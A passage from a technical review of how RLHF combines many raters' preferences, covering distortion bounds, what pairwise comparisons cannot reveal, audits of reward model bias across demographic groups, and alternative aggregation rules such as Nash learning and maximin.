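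*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) found a similar pattern in another averaging method, from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). That method used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It used 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people, about 14 each, to estimate how much weight each person gave to features of the possible victims, such as their age. It then averaged the weights across people to get one set for the car.

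Feffer and colleagues analysed this method mathematically, without new data. They assumed two groups whose members all agree with one another, and represented each group's weights as an arrow of length one. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The car follows the direction of the average arrow. Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of disputes. For a minority of 30%, their model gives these results:

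| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | Just under 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority loses the most when it disagrees most with the majority, which is when it most needs protection. Averaging weights takes account of how strongly each group favours one outcome, so the minority still wins disputes where its own score difference is large and the majority's is small.

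If the groups misreport their weights, the minority can lose even those disputes. In the 90° case, the majority can tilt its reported arrow about 25° from its true one, away from the minority's. The average then points in the majority's true direction, and the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists if the angle between the groups' true arrows is below about 155°. Above that, no outcome is stable because at least one group can always do better by changing its report.

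They argue informally that this can happen without a conspiracy if people know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Paid raters who compare chatbot responses seldom know either, and they have little to gain from the result. Organised users who click on feedback buttons are a more plausible threat. The method also averages a separate model for each person, whereas RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's pooled choices. The study is therefore better evidence that averaging can disadvantage minorities than of how much they lose in chatbot training.

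### A test on simulated raters

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to directly measure the harm from pooling. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise responses of 20 to 35 words, another detailed ones of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical ones of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80 to 85% of the time and made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

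The researchers compared a single pooled reward model with their method, Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF). PA-RLHF sorts raters into three clusters by the content and length of the responses they prefer, then trains a separate reward model for each cluster. The researchers held back a quarter of the raters for testing.

| Agreement with raters' choices | One pooled model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
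| Group labelled "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First group labelled "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group labelled "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best- and worst-served group | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets the majority dominate, but their three groups had 20 members each, so none was a majority. The pooled model also did slightly worse than a coin toss overall. A single model that always chose the more popular response in each pair would match at least half of all choices, so this result suggests that the pooled model learned little that carried over to new raters. It was a simple logistic regression on fixed text representations, and a stronger model might have done better.

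The 21-point improvement in overall agreement is too large to put down to chance, but the narrowing of the gap between groups is much less certain. A quarter of 971 comparisons is about 243, or roughly 80 per group. With so few, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points between three equally well-served groups. PA-RLHF may therefore have removed the real gap entirely or hardly reduced it.

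We should also expect separate models to help here, because the researchers built the data from three groups and then looked for three clusters. Even so, the clusters matched the true groups only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The method needs some of a new rater's preferences to choose a model for her, and the paper doesn't explain whether the same answers were also used to test that model. The researchers scored existing responses and never trained a language model on the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether users in any group would have received better answers.

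## What can comparisons not reveal, whatever rule is used?

A pairwise comparison records which response a rater prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. If the raters don't mind whether the daughter respects her father's wish (response A) or invites him to move in (response B), they will split about 50–50. They will also split 50–50 if half of them think A is the only decent advice and the other half think the same of B. With one anonymous answer per rater, the data look the same in both cases, so no voting rule or training loss can distinguish them, however many raters there are.

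This matters most to a developer who wants to avoid harming a minority badly. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both are worth 2 on average, and a vote between them ends in a tie. To protect the worst-served people, the developer should pick the response that everybody values at 2. But if the two responses swapped values, the vote would still be a tie, and the developer should pick the other response.

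### Asking the same rater twice

A second answer from the same person helps, provided the noise in the two answers is independent. Indifferent raters repeat their first answer half the time, while firmly divided raters nearly always do. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a measure of persistent disagreement. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let m_i be the average answer that rater i would give if asked many times. Then

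persistent disagreement = variance of m_i across raters = 2 × (chance that two raters disagree − chance that one rater contradicts herself)

When choices split 50–50, this measure is 0 if every rater is indifferent and 1 if no rater ever changes her answer. If half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time, two random raters disagree 50% of the time, and a rater asked twice contradicts herself 18% of the time. The measure is then 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64.

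Without repeats, a 70–30 split is compatible with any value from 0 to 0.84. It is also compatible with up to 60% of raters having no preference and choosing at random because the form makes them choose. Repeats cannot reveal these hidden ties, since a random choice looks the same whether the rater finds both responses equally good or cannot make up her mind. Detecting the ties requires a "no preference" option.

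Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions on which a developer should do one of three things: average out noise, personalise the response, or ask for more information. Ordinary comparisons were little better than guessing at identifying which case applied. Adding only repeated questions, or only a "no preference" option, still left two of the three cases indistinguishable, and only adding both reliably identified all three. The simulated raters followed the model behind the formulas, so the results are not evidence that real raters follow it. A real rater may remember her first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make an indifferent population look divided.

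The method also needs many answers to each question. In the simulation, 64 or fewer repeated pairs of answers were enough, but the paper's mathematical guarantee would require about 9,000 to classify one such question with 95% confidence. Most preference datasets have only one answer per comparison.

How consistently someone chooses A over B also doesn't show how strongly she prefers it. Someone who always slightly prefers A chooses it as reliably as someone who would be appalled by B. The Bradley-Terry model links consistency to strength by assuming that people make fewer mistakes when they care more, and several of the results below depend on this assumption.

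### Richer questions

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of features and each rater by a weight on each feature, so a response's utility to a rater is the weighted sum of its features. The paper proves that one comparison per rater, from enough raters, identifies the average weights and therefore the response with the highest average utility. It does not identify how much the weights vary between raters, which any objective that accounts for inequality needs. Two comparisons per rater, which need not ask the same question, identify the whole distribution of weights.

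Suppose one population is evenly divided over whether advice should stress family duty, and nobody in it cares about tone. A second population is evenly divided over formal and casual tone, and nobody in it cares about duty. Any single comparison between responses that differ in both respects splits either population 50–50. Now give each rater two choices:

- a formal response that stresses duty, or a casual one that doesn't
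- a casual response that stresses duty, or a formal one that doesn't

In the population divided over duty, each rater picks the response that stresses duty both times or neither time, while in the population divided over tone, every rater picks it once. The developer can therefore tell which feature divides people and look for responses that are neutral on it.

Ge and colleagues also prove that one graded answer per rater is enough if it records whether the preference exceeds some threshold of strength. For these results, they assume that utility is linear in the features and that the developer can construct a comparison with any desired mix of differences in features. They also assume that every rater's weights have the same overall size, which is a big assumption because it means that no rater cares more than another about the responses in general.

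Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can provide information that pairwise comparisons cannot. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal how the utilities of different responses are correlated in a probit model, where those utilities follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose raters see A, B and a reworded version of A, and every pair splits 50–50. If people's opinions of the three are unrelated, each wins a third of best-of-three votes. If the same people like both versions of A, B wins half the votes and the two versions share the rest. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three answers identify essentially the whole model under suitable conditions. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine responses at a time, which gives at least as much information, but the standard loss treats each ranking as separate pairs and so discards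 the extra information.

Response times might help without extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until it reaches a boundary and then chooses. Stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. If all raters share the same boundary, times and choices together reveal the average preference of an anonymous population, even when the boundary is unknown. Standard datasets do not yet include response times, though recording them would be easy. Assuming a shared boundary could be unfair to some raters. Those who are still learning English may answer slowly because they are reading carefully, and the method could underestimate the strength of their preferences.

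### How much must the developer know about each rater?

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study this question for DPO and similar methods. They assume several types of user, each with its own reward function, and aim for the policy that maximises the average reward across types. They prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine even how responses rank by average reward.

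Suppose there are three equally common types of people. The first prefers A to B by odds of 99 to 1, and the other two each prefer B by 4 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is higher by ln 99, about 4.6, for the first type, and B's is higher by ln 4, about 1.4, for each of the others. A therefore has the higher average reward, but B gets 54% of the pooled votes.

If the developer can link two answers to the same person, even without knowing who it was, a partial correction becomes possible. Write Δ_i for the difference in reward between two responses for person i, and Δ̄ for its average. Then

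average of σ(Δ_i) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ × σ″(Δ̄) × variance of Δ_i

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard DPO in effect ignores the last term. Linked answers allow the developer to estimate the variance and put the term back. In a small simulation, this moved the policy closer to the best one, though the approximation is poor when people differ greatly.

If every type answers every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly, but only by using the pairs on which all types agree. In the example, all three types choose A 4% of the time (0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2) and B 0.64% of the time (0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8). The ratio is 6.2, and its logarithm, 1.8, is the sum of the three reward differences. The other 95% of the data goes unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of the kind they study that trains the policy directly and converges on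 the right answer must discard every case of disagreement.

They tested the approach by training Llama-3-8B on choices by three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. However, they redrew the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so each training example used more judgments than in the standard method. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores would use all the data, but it would take more computation and storage.

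Comparisons also cannot show who is worst off, even if the developer knows exactly how often each person would choose each response. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards leaves their choices unchanged, but it can change who counts as worst off. Suppose Ana values A at 1 and B at 0, while Ben values A at 0 and B at 2. If we add 5 to both of Ana's values, B is better for the worst-off person. If we add 5 to both of Ben's instead, A is better. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. A maximin objective, which maximises the reward of whichever group is worst served, therefore needs an assumption about the zero point of each group's reward scale. Ge and colleagues' linear model includes such an assumption, which is partly why two comparisons are enough there.

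### How much average welfare can be lost?

The loss from missing information has a standard measure, distortion. It is the worst-case value, over all populations that a model of choice allows, of

highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the trained policy

A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and assume that a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η × (u(y) − u(y′))). Here u is the person's utility, and η measures how reliably choices follow it. (The paper writes β for η, which has nothing to do with optimisation strength.) They prove that if each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

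D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) ÷ (1 − e^(−η))

Reward learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a distortion of at most D(η)². For large η, its distortion is at least about η, which is twice the minimum.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for reward learning without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
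| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that perfectly reliable choices no longer reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose η is 5, a fifth of raters value B at 1 and A at 0, and the rest value A at 0.1 and B at 0. The first group chooses B almost every time, while the second chooses A only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Overall, the choices split 50–50, although B is worth 2.5 times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues' proof places one response like B among many others and makes every pair split 50–50, so no rule can identify that response except by chance.

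Reward learning can do far worse once a penalty keeps the policy near its starting model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with a favourite response, a mediocre one and a niche one. Most people value them at 1, 1/η and 0, while a tiny minority likes only the niche one. Almost every comparison involves the favourite, but the starting model hardly ever produces it, so the policy can realistically choose only between the other two. If η is 10 and the minority is one person in 5,000, the niche response beats the favourite slightly more often than the mediocre one does. The niche response therefore gets a higher score than the mediocre one, although the mediocre one is worth 500 times as much on average.

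This happens only if the favourite appears in the comparisons over 20,000 times as often as either of the others, a mismatch well outside the range in which *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* found only moderate losses. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy directly on pairwise win rates, achieves D(η) in all these settings.

Even a distortion of 1 would not protect a minority, because the measure averages over everyone. Brodkey and colleagues extend the bound D(η) to every group on a predefined list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the policy respond differently to members of different groups. They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person and six groups. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning gave everyone the same mix of coffees. Serving the four coffees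 equally often, which requires no training, gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better without training than with Nash learning on the whole population. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, and the method needs to know which groups each user belongs to.

### When every rater agrees

A reward model can lose information that the comparisons contain. If every rater prefers one response to another, the model should score that response higher. This condition is called unanimity or Pareto optimality. Reward learning meets it when each response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that reward learning can violate it when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features.

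An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose the features are how much a response stresses independence and how warm it is. A 60% majority values both equally, while the other 40% dislikes any stress on independence and doesn't care about warmth. The model learns from an equal number of comparisons for each pair of the first three responses below, along with near-copies of those responses.

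| Response | Independence | Warmth | Value to majority | Value to minority | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, reworded | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −0.003 |

The raters split 60–40 on every pair of the first three responses, so the best scores for them are evenly spaced. "Strong" and "moderate" differ only in independence, so one unit of independence must be worth one step. "Moderate" and "neutral" are also one step apart but differ in warmth as well as independence, so warmth gets a weight of about zero. The reworded response is slightly warmer and stresses independence slightly less, so everyone prefers it to the original, but the model scores it lower.

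*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the spread between scores to a limited budget. Disagreement between raters limits how far apart the scores can be, and minimizing the loss allocates most of that spread to comparisons that are common or involve large differences. The scores can therefore fail to reflect a small, rare difference, even if all raters agree about it.

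Their paper also shows that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. But the counterexamples use more responses as the model grows. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. The proofs therefore don't show how often a large reward model trained on real data would fail.

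Hollender and Kraiczy restore unanimity for weighted sums while keeping the usual kind of loss. Under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and all involve differences of the same size. No real dataset looks like this, and the model can still contradict consistent majority preferences, but the result suggests that developers should pay attention to which comparisons they collect. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* instead proposes replacing the loss with a voting rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majorities.

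Hundreds of raters rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. A response could then earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimity, order any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person always decide. Scores put responses in order, so the theorem applies to a reward model that can give each response any score. Such a model ranks responses by Borda count, which respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it must break the second condition. It did so when adding the care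 home to the comparisons reversed the order of A and B.

The theorem concerns rankings, not training losses. A loss can still have a well-defined minimum, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much welfare a trained policy loses. It also doesn't explain the failure of unanimity above, which comes from limiting the scores that a reward model can give.

It also doesn't rule out methods that use the strength of people's preferences. Ranking responses by average utility meets all three conditions, since adding a care home to the list does not change what A and B are worth to anyone. But this requires utilities that can be compared between people, and anonymous comparisons do not provide them. Shirali and colleagues use a robust version of Arrow's theorem in one of their proofs that such comparisons cannot identify the ranking by average reward.

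## How unequal are the results in practice?

Audits of reward models report three kinds of inequality. A reward model may agree less often with one group's choices, give lower scores to text in one group's dialect, or score the same answer differently when the prompt describes a different person. Only agreement with raters' choices directly measures whether some raters count for less. A reward model could score African American English below mainstream English and still match Black raters' choices as often as anyone's, for instance if Black raters also prefer chatbots to write in mainstream English. It could also score both dialects equally but consistently favor answers rejected by raters who think an 82-year-old father should move in with his family.

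### Agreement with raters' choices

Li and colleagues ran the broadest audit of agreement between reward models and people. They tested nine open models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the choices people made in PRISM, and grouped those people by nine attributes. Depending on the model, the gap in agreement was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points between religious groups and 0.8 to 5.6 points between genders. They conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most.

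These gaps are hard to compare because sampling noise inflates the difference between the highest and lowest rates, especially when there are many small groups. Each extra group adds another chance of an extreme result. PRISM had 711 non-religious participants but six followers of folk religions, five Hindus and three Sikhs. The three Sikhs supplied 52 of about 27,000 interactions, each a prompt and the responses to it. An agreement rate based on 52 independent comparisons would typically be off by about 7 percentage points.

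The last column of this table estimates the average gap that chance alone would produce if the model's true agreement rate were 64% for every group and each interaction provided one independent comparison.

| Attribute | Groups | People in the smallest group | Gaps across the nine models | Median gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 10.1 | about 11 |
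| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 7.4 | about 5 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 6.0 | about 5.5 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 5.8 | about 3.5 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 4.4 | about 2 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 2.3 | about 2 |

The typical gaps by religion and gender are no larger than chance would produce. Religion may therefore look worse than gender mainly because its smallest groups are so small. The gaps by age and location exceed the chance level more clearly. These estimates of the chance level are rough, because some interactions include several comparisons, which would lower the expected gaps, and one person's choices resemble each other, which would raise them. Testing nine models does little to reduce the uncertainty, because all nine were tested on the same three Sikhs.

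Li and colleagues also ran chi-squared tests, which take group sizes into account. For the model RISE-Judge, the religion gap of 10.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). A smaller gap of 7.8 points, in a model based on Google's Gemma, was significant (p = 0.0003). Differences by location were significant for eight of the nine models. But the tests treat each comparison as if it came from a different person, so they overstate the certainty. Auditors could avoid this by repeatedly shuffling people into random groups of the same sizes and checking how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

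The audit is therefore reasonable evidence of differences of a few points between places and age groups. Because three people are too few to tell, it is weak evidence that religious minorities fare worst, but it doesn't show that they are treated equally either.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as if it belonged to a particular group, then scored the answers with a reward model. "Non-religious" answers averaged −6.3 and "Buddhist" ones −7.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that scores 0.9 higher wins 71% of comparisons. No Buddhists took part, so the result concerns GPT-4o's idea of what a Buddhist would say and isn't further evidence about raters.

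Li and colleagues checked the geographic pattern by scoring public statements about civic values from seven countries. Statements from Italy, Germany and France scored well above those from Canada and Australia, which they take as support for the pattern. But in the GPT-4o experiment, answers written for Northern America were among the highest-scoring. Scores varied by place in both tests, but the places that scored well were different.

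### Comparing reward models with opinion polls

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents. The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and 60 demographic groups. A reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and a softmax function turned the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Yang treated these percentages as the model's opinions and compared them with the share of each group that had chosen each answer. For answers on an ordered scale, the match is

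match = 1 − (distance between the two distributions ÷ largest possible distance)

The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move, multiplied by how many steps along the scale it would move. Suppose 40% of a group choose "good", 40% "neither" and 20% "bad". Three reward models would match this group as follows:

| Scores for good, neither, bad | Resulting opinions | Match |
|---|---|---|
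| 1, 0, −1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.81 |
| 2, 0, −2 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33% each | 0.90 |

The first two models rank the answers identically, but the second matches the group less well because its scores are further apart. The third favors no answer and gets the best match. This helps explain why the absolute match depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, for example, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. More widely spaced scores tend to lower the match with every group, so the order of the groups changes less.

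That order was fairly similar across models on the Pew questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The models best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. Yang also tried describing a group in the prompt or telling the model to answer as a member, but neither reliably improved the match with that group.

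The stability varied by attribute, with a correlation of 0.91 for income groups, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. Citizenship has only two groups to rank, citizens and non-citizens, and the correlation is 0.05 if five of the seven models put one group first and two put the other first. On PRISM, the correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

Some of the consistency may also come from the measure. Yang expected all groups to have similar average ranks if the models' preferences were unrelated. But a group that is evenly divided on most questions will tend to match a wide range of models fairly well, including indifferent ones, while a group with strong shared views will match only models that share them. Religious groups and people at the political extremes may rank low partly for this reason. Randomly reassigning each model's scores among the answers would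 show how much of the ranking remains when the scores no longer reflect the model's preferences.

The study also provides little evidence about recent systems, because Yang ran the models in 2024. Choosing a survey answer is a different task from judging a chatbot's advice. The study measures whether a model's opinions resemble a group's, which is related to but not the same as how often the model would agree with that group's choices.

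### Dialect and stereotypes

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Some of the African American Language texts were machine translations and others were written by people. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language, and they often scored those texts lower than their mainstream counterparts.

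The accuracy result is closer to a fairness problem for raters, because the reward model may score responses less reliably in conversations with people who write in the dialect. The lower scores are harder to interpret. Training on them could lead a chatbot to treat a user's way of speaking as inferior, but they don't show that the model goes against Black raters' preferences, since some of these raters may find it patronising when a chatbot imitates how they speak. Mire and colleagues therefore treat the desired behaviour as an open ethical question.

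Other audits look for stereotypes in the content. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. The two tendencies cancel out in an overall score, which hides both. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly preferred irrelevant responses to coherent but stereotypical ones. A model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

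### Changing who the prompt describes

In an identity-swap test, the auditor changes the person described in the prompt and keeps everything else the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, using requests where race or gender should not affect the answer. The model scored the same response under both versions of each prompt. Scores averaged 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and 0.24 higher for a man than for a woman. The white version got the higher score in 69% of comparisons and the male version in 74%.

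Most of this difference has no effect on training. Developers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 0.24 to every response for white users changes nothing. But the difference also depended on which version of the prompt had produced the response:

| Prompt that produced the response | Extra score under the white or male version |
|---|---|
| White | 0.33 |
| Black | 0.15 |
| Male | 0.38 |
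| Female | 0.09 |

The first two numbers differ because, besides favouring white users, the model gives each response a bonus of about 0.09 when scoring it under the prompt that produced it. Without this bonus, they would be equal. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. Suppose a response written for a white user and one written for a Black user have the same average score across the two versions of the prompt. Each then leads by 0.09 under its own version. At β = 10, a policy that started out equally likely to give either response would give each user the one written for their race 71% of the time, although the request doesn't call for different answers.

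Reward models that score AI-generated pictures show a similar bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. Two models trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of white people highest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For occupations, reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that some of the matched images also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

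Identity-swap tests may understate bias when the comparison is obvious. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the claimants visibly differed by race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the test disguised the comparison by also varying the claimants' circumstances, equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender, and differences between groups became three to four times as large. The study tested decisions by language models rather than scores from reward models. Its warning applies less directly to the test by Demir and colleagues, because a reward model that sees one prompt at a time has no side-by-side comparison to recognise.

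### Where do the gaps come from?

Li and colleagues suggest that agreement gaps by location, ethnicity and religion reflect the uneven global distribution of raters. This is plausible, but they didn't test it in their audit, and several other causes could produce the same gaps.

Some groups may ask about subjects that are harder to judge. *DualEval* (2026) measured how often one company's reward model agreed with human choices in different kinds of task, and found 87.5% agreement on mathematics but 71.5% in a miscellaneous category. If half of one group's prompts were about mathematics and half were miscellaneous, while another group's were all miscellaneous, the model would agree with the first group 79.5% of the time and the second 71.5%, even if it treated both groups identically on every subject. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so such differences could have affected Li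 and colleagues' results. The participants also compared different responses, and a group that happened to see closely matched pairs would have a lower agreement rate.

Differences in how consistently people choose have a similar effect, because no model can reliably match the choices of people who often contradict themselves. This could affect the gap between people with different levels of English proficiency.

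Pretraining also affects what reward models favor, before raters make any choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that the values they reward differ according to the language model they were built from. They had the models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then used psychologists' word lists to identify which values scored highest. They also trained their own reward models from different starting models, using the same source and amount of preference data, and the differences remained. This is good evidence that recruiting better raters would not remove every bias. It doesn't show how much pretraining contributes to agreement gaps, because the study measured values rather than different groups' choices.

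Li and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the effects of pretraining and preference data. Two of their reward models started from the same Mistral model but were trained on different preference data, and their location gaps were 8.1 and 5.1 points. Two others were trained on the same preference data but started from Llama and Gemma models, and their location gaps were 6.2 and 5.8 points. This suggests that preference data matters more than pretraining, but the second pair's gaps for marital status differed more, at 2.3 and 7.3 points. The models in that pair also differ in size and training method, so these comparisons can't establish which matters more.

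Separating the causes requires changing one of them at a time:

| Possible cause | What to vary or measure | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Which group's choices train the reward model | Starting model, prompts and responses |
| Subjects and responses | Whether groups judge their own pairs or a shared set | Reward model and people |
| Pretraining | The starting model | Preference data and training method |
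| Inconsistent answers | How often each group repeats its own choices | Prompts and responses |

Meta's Community Alignment dataset would suit the first two tests, because it records who its raters were and many of them judged the same prompts. If a gap disappeared when all groups judged the same pairs, the likely cause would be that the groups had judged different subjects or responses. If the gap remained but shrank when the reward model learned from more of the badly served group's choices, the original mix of raters would be at least part of the cause.

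### From reward models to users

A gap in a reward model matters to users only if it affects what the trained model writes. An early study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), compared language models before and after alignment. According to Li and colleagues' summary, alignment changed the models' performance unequally for people in different parts of the world. Such a comparison can show that training widened a gap, but not whether the reward model, the prompts or something else caused it.

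The experiment by Demir and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They first fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 prompts that didn't refer to people, so it would start with as little bias as possible. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with the Skywork reward model. The model became more helpful, but differences between groups grew on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Its open-ended responses also contained more stereotypes and unrequested comments about identity, according to three AI judges.

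Some of this might happen whenever a model learns to take the people in a prompt into account. To reduce the reward model's contribution, the researchers tried a training method that scores the responses written for both groups under the same prompt and penalises the difference. The resulting model was similarly helpful, and its bias grew less. This supports the explanation that the reward model's higher scores for tailored answers were partly responsible, but no method restored the starting model's even treatment. The experiment used one small model and covered only Black and white people, and women and men.

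The changes can be larger in images. Abdel Magid and colleagues started with pictures of people of different races and prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then raised each picture's reward by adjusting the random noise from which the image model generated it. When HPS provided the reward, 89% of the pictures of non-white people ended up looking white, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Pictures of white people overwhelmingly stayed white. When the researchers lowered the reward instead, non-white people mostly kept their apparent race, which suggests that the reward caused the shift and not just the repeated editing. However, the researchers used CLIP to classify race, so its errors could have affected the percentages.

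In a separate test with PickScore, the share of images flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. Some of this may reflect the preferences of the people whose choices trained PickScore. Even an accurate reward model can therefore be harmful if it reproduces a preference for sexualised pictures of women.

These experiments show that biases in how a reward model scores content can carry over into what a trained or optimised model produces, but not that the groups with the lowest agreement rates in Li and colleagues' audit get worse answers from a finished chatbot. Li and colleagues call it an open question how far a fairer reward model leads to a fairer language model. Developers could investigate this by having people from each group compare responses from before and after training, without telling them which is which.

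## Can the aggregation rule be changed to protect minorities?

Suppose 90 raters value only response A, which tells the daughter to respect her father's wish to live alone, and ten value only response B, which tells her to invite him to move in. Each rater's reward is 1 for the response they value and 0 for the other. If nothing penalises the policy for leaving its starting point, four ways of combining these preferences give three different results:

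| Method | How often the policy gives A | Average reward of the 90 | Average reward of the ten | Average reward of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Proportional rule | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Maximin objective | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Each method rests on a different idea of fairness. The pooled reward model counts every comparison equally and favours whatever does best on average. Nash learning extends majority rule, so a policy is acceptable if no other policy would beat it in a vote. The proportional rule gives every rater an equal share of the output, as if the developer picked a rater at random for each conversation and gave the response that rater likes best. The maximin objective scores a policy only by how it treats the worst-served group, regardless of that group's size.

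The same votes can therefore give the ten anything from none of the output to half of it, depending on the aggregation rule. Each increase in their share lowers the average reward, because the two groups in this example want incompatible things.

### Why Nash learning does not help the ten

Nash learning does without a single score per response. It trains the policy directly on how often people prefer one response to another, as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and the one whose response a random rater prefers wins. Training looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

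maximise, over policies, the lowest chance of winning against any rival policy

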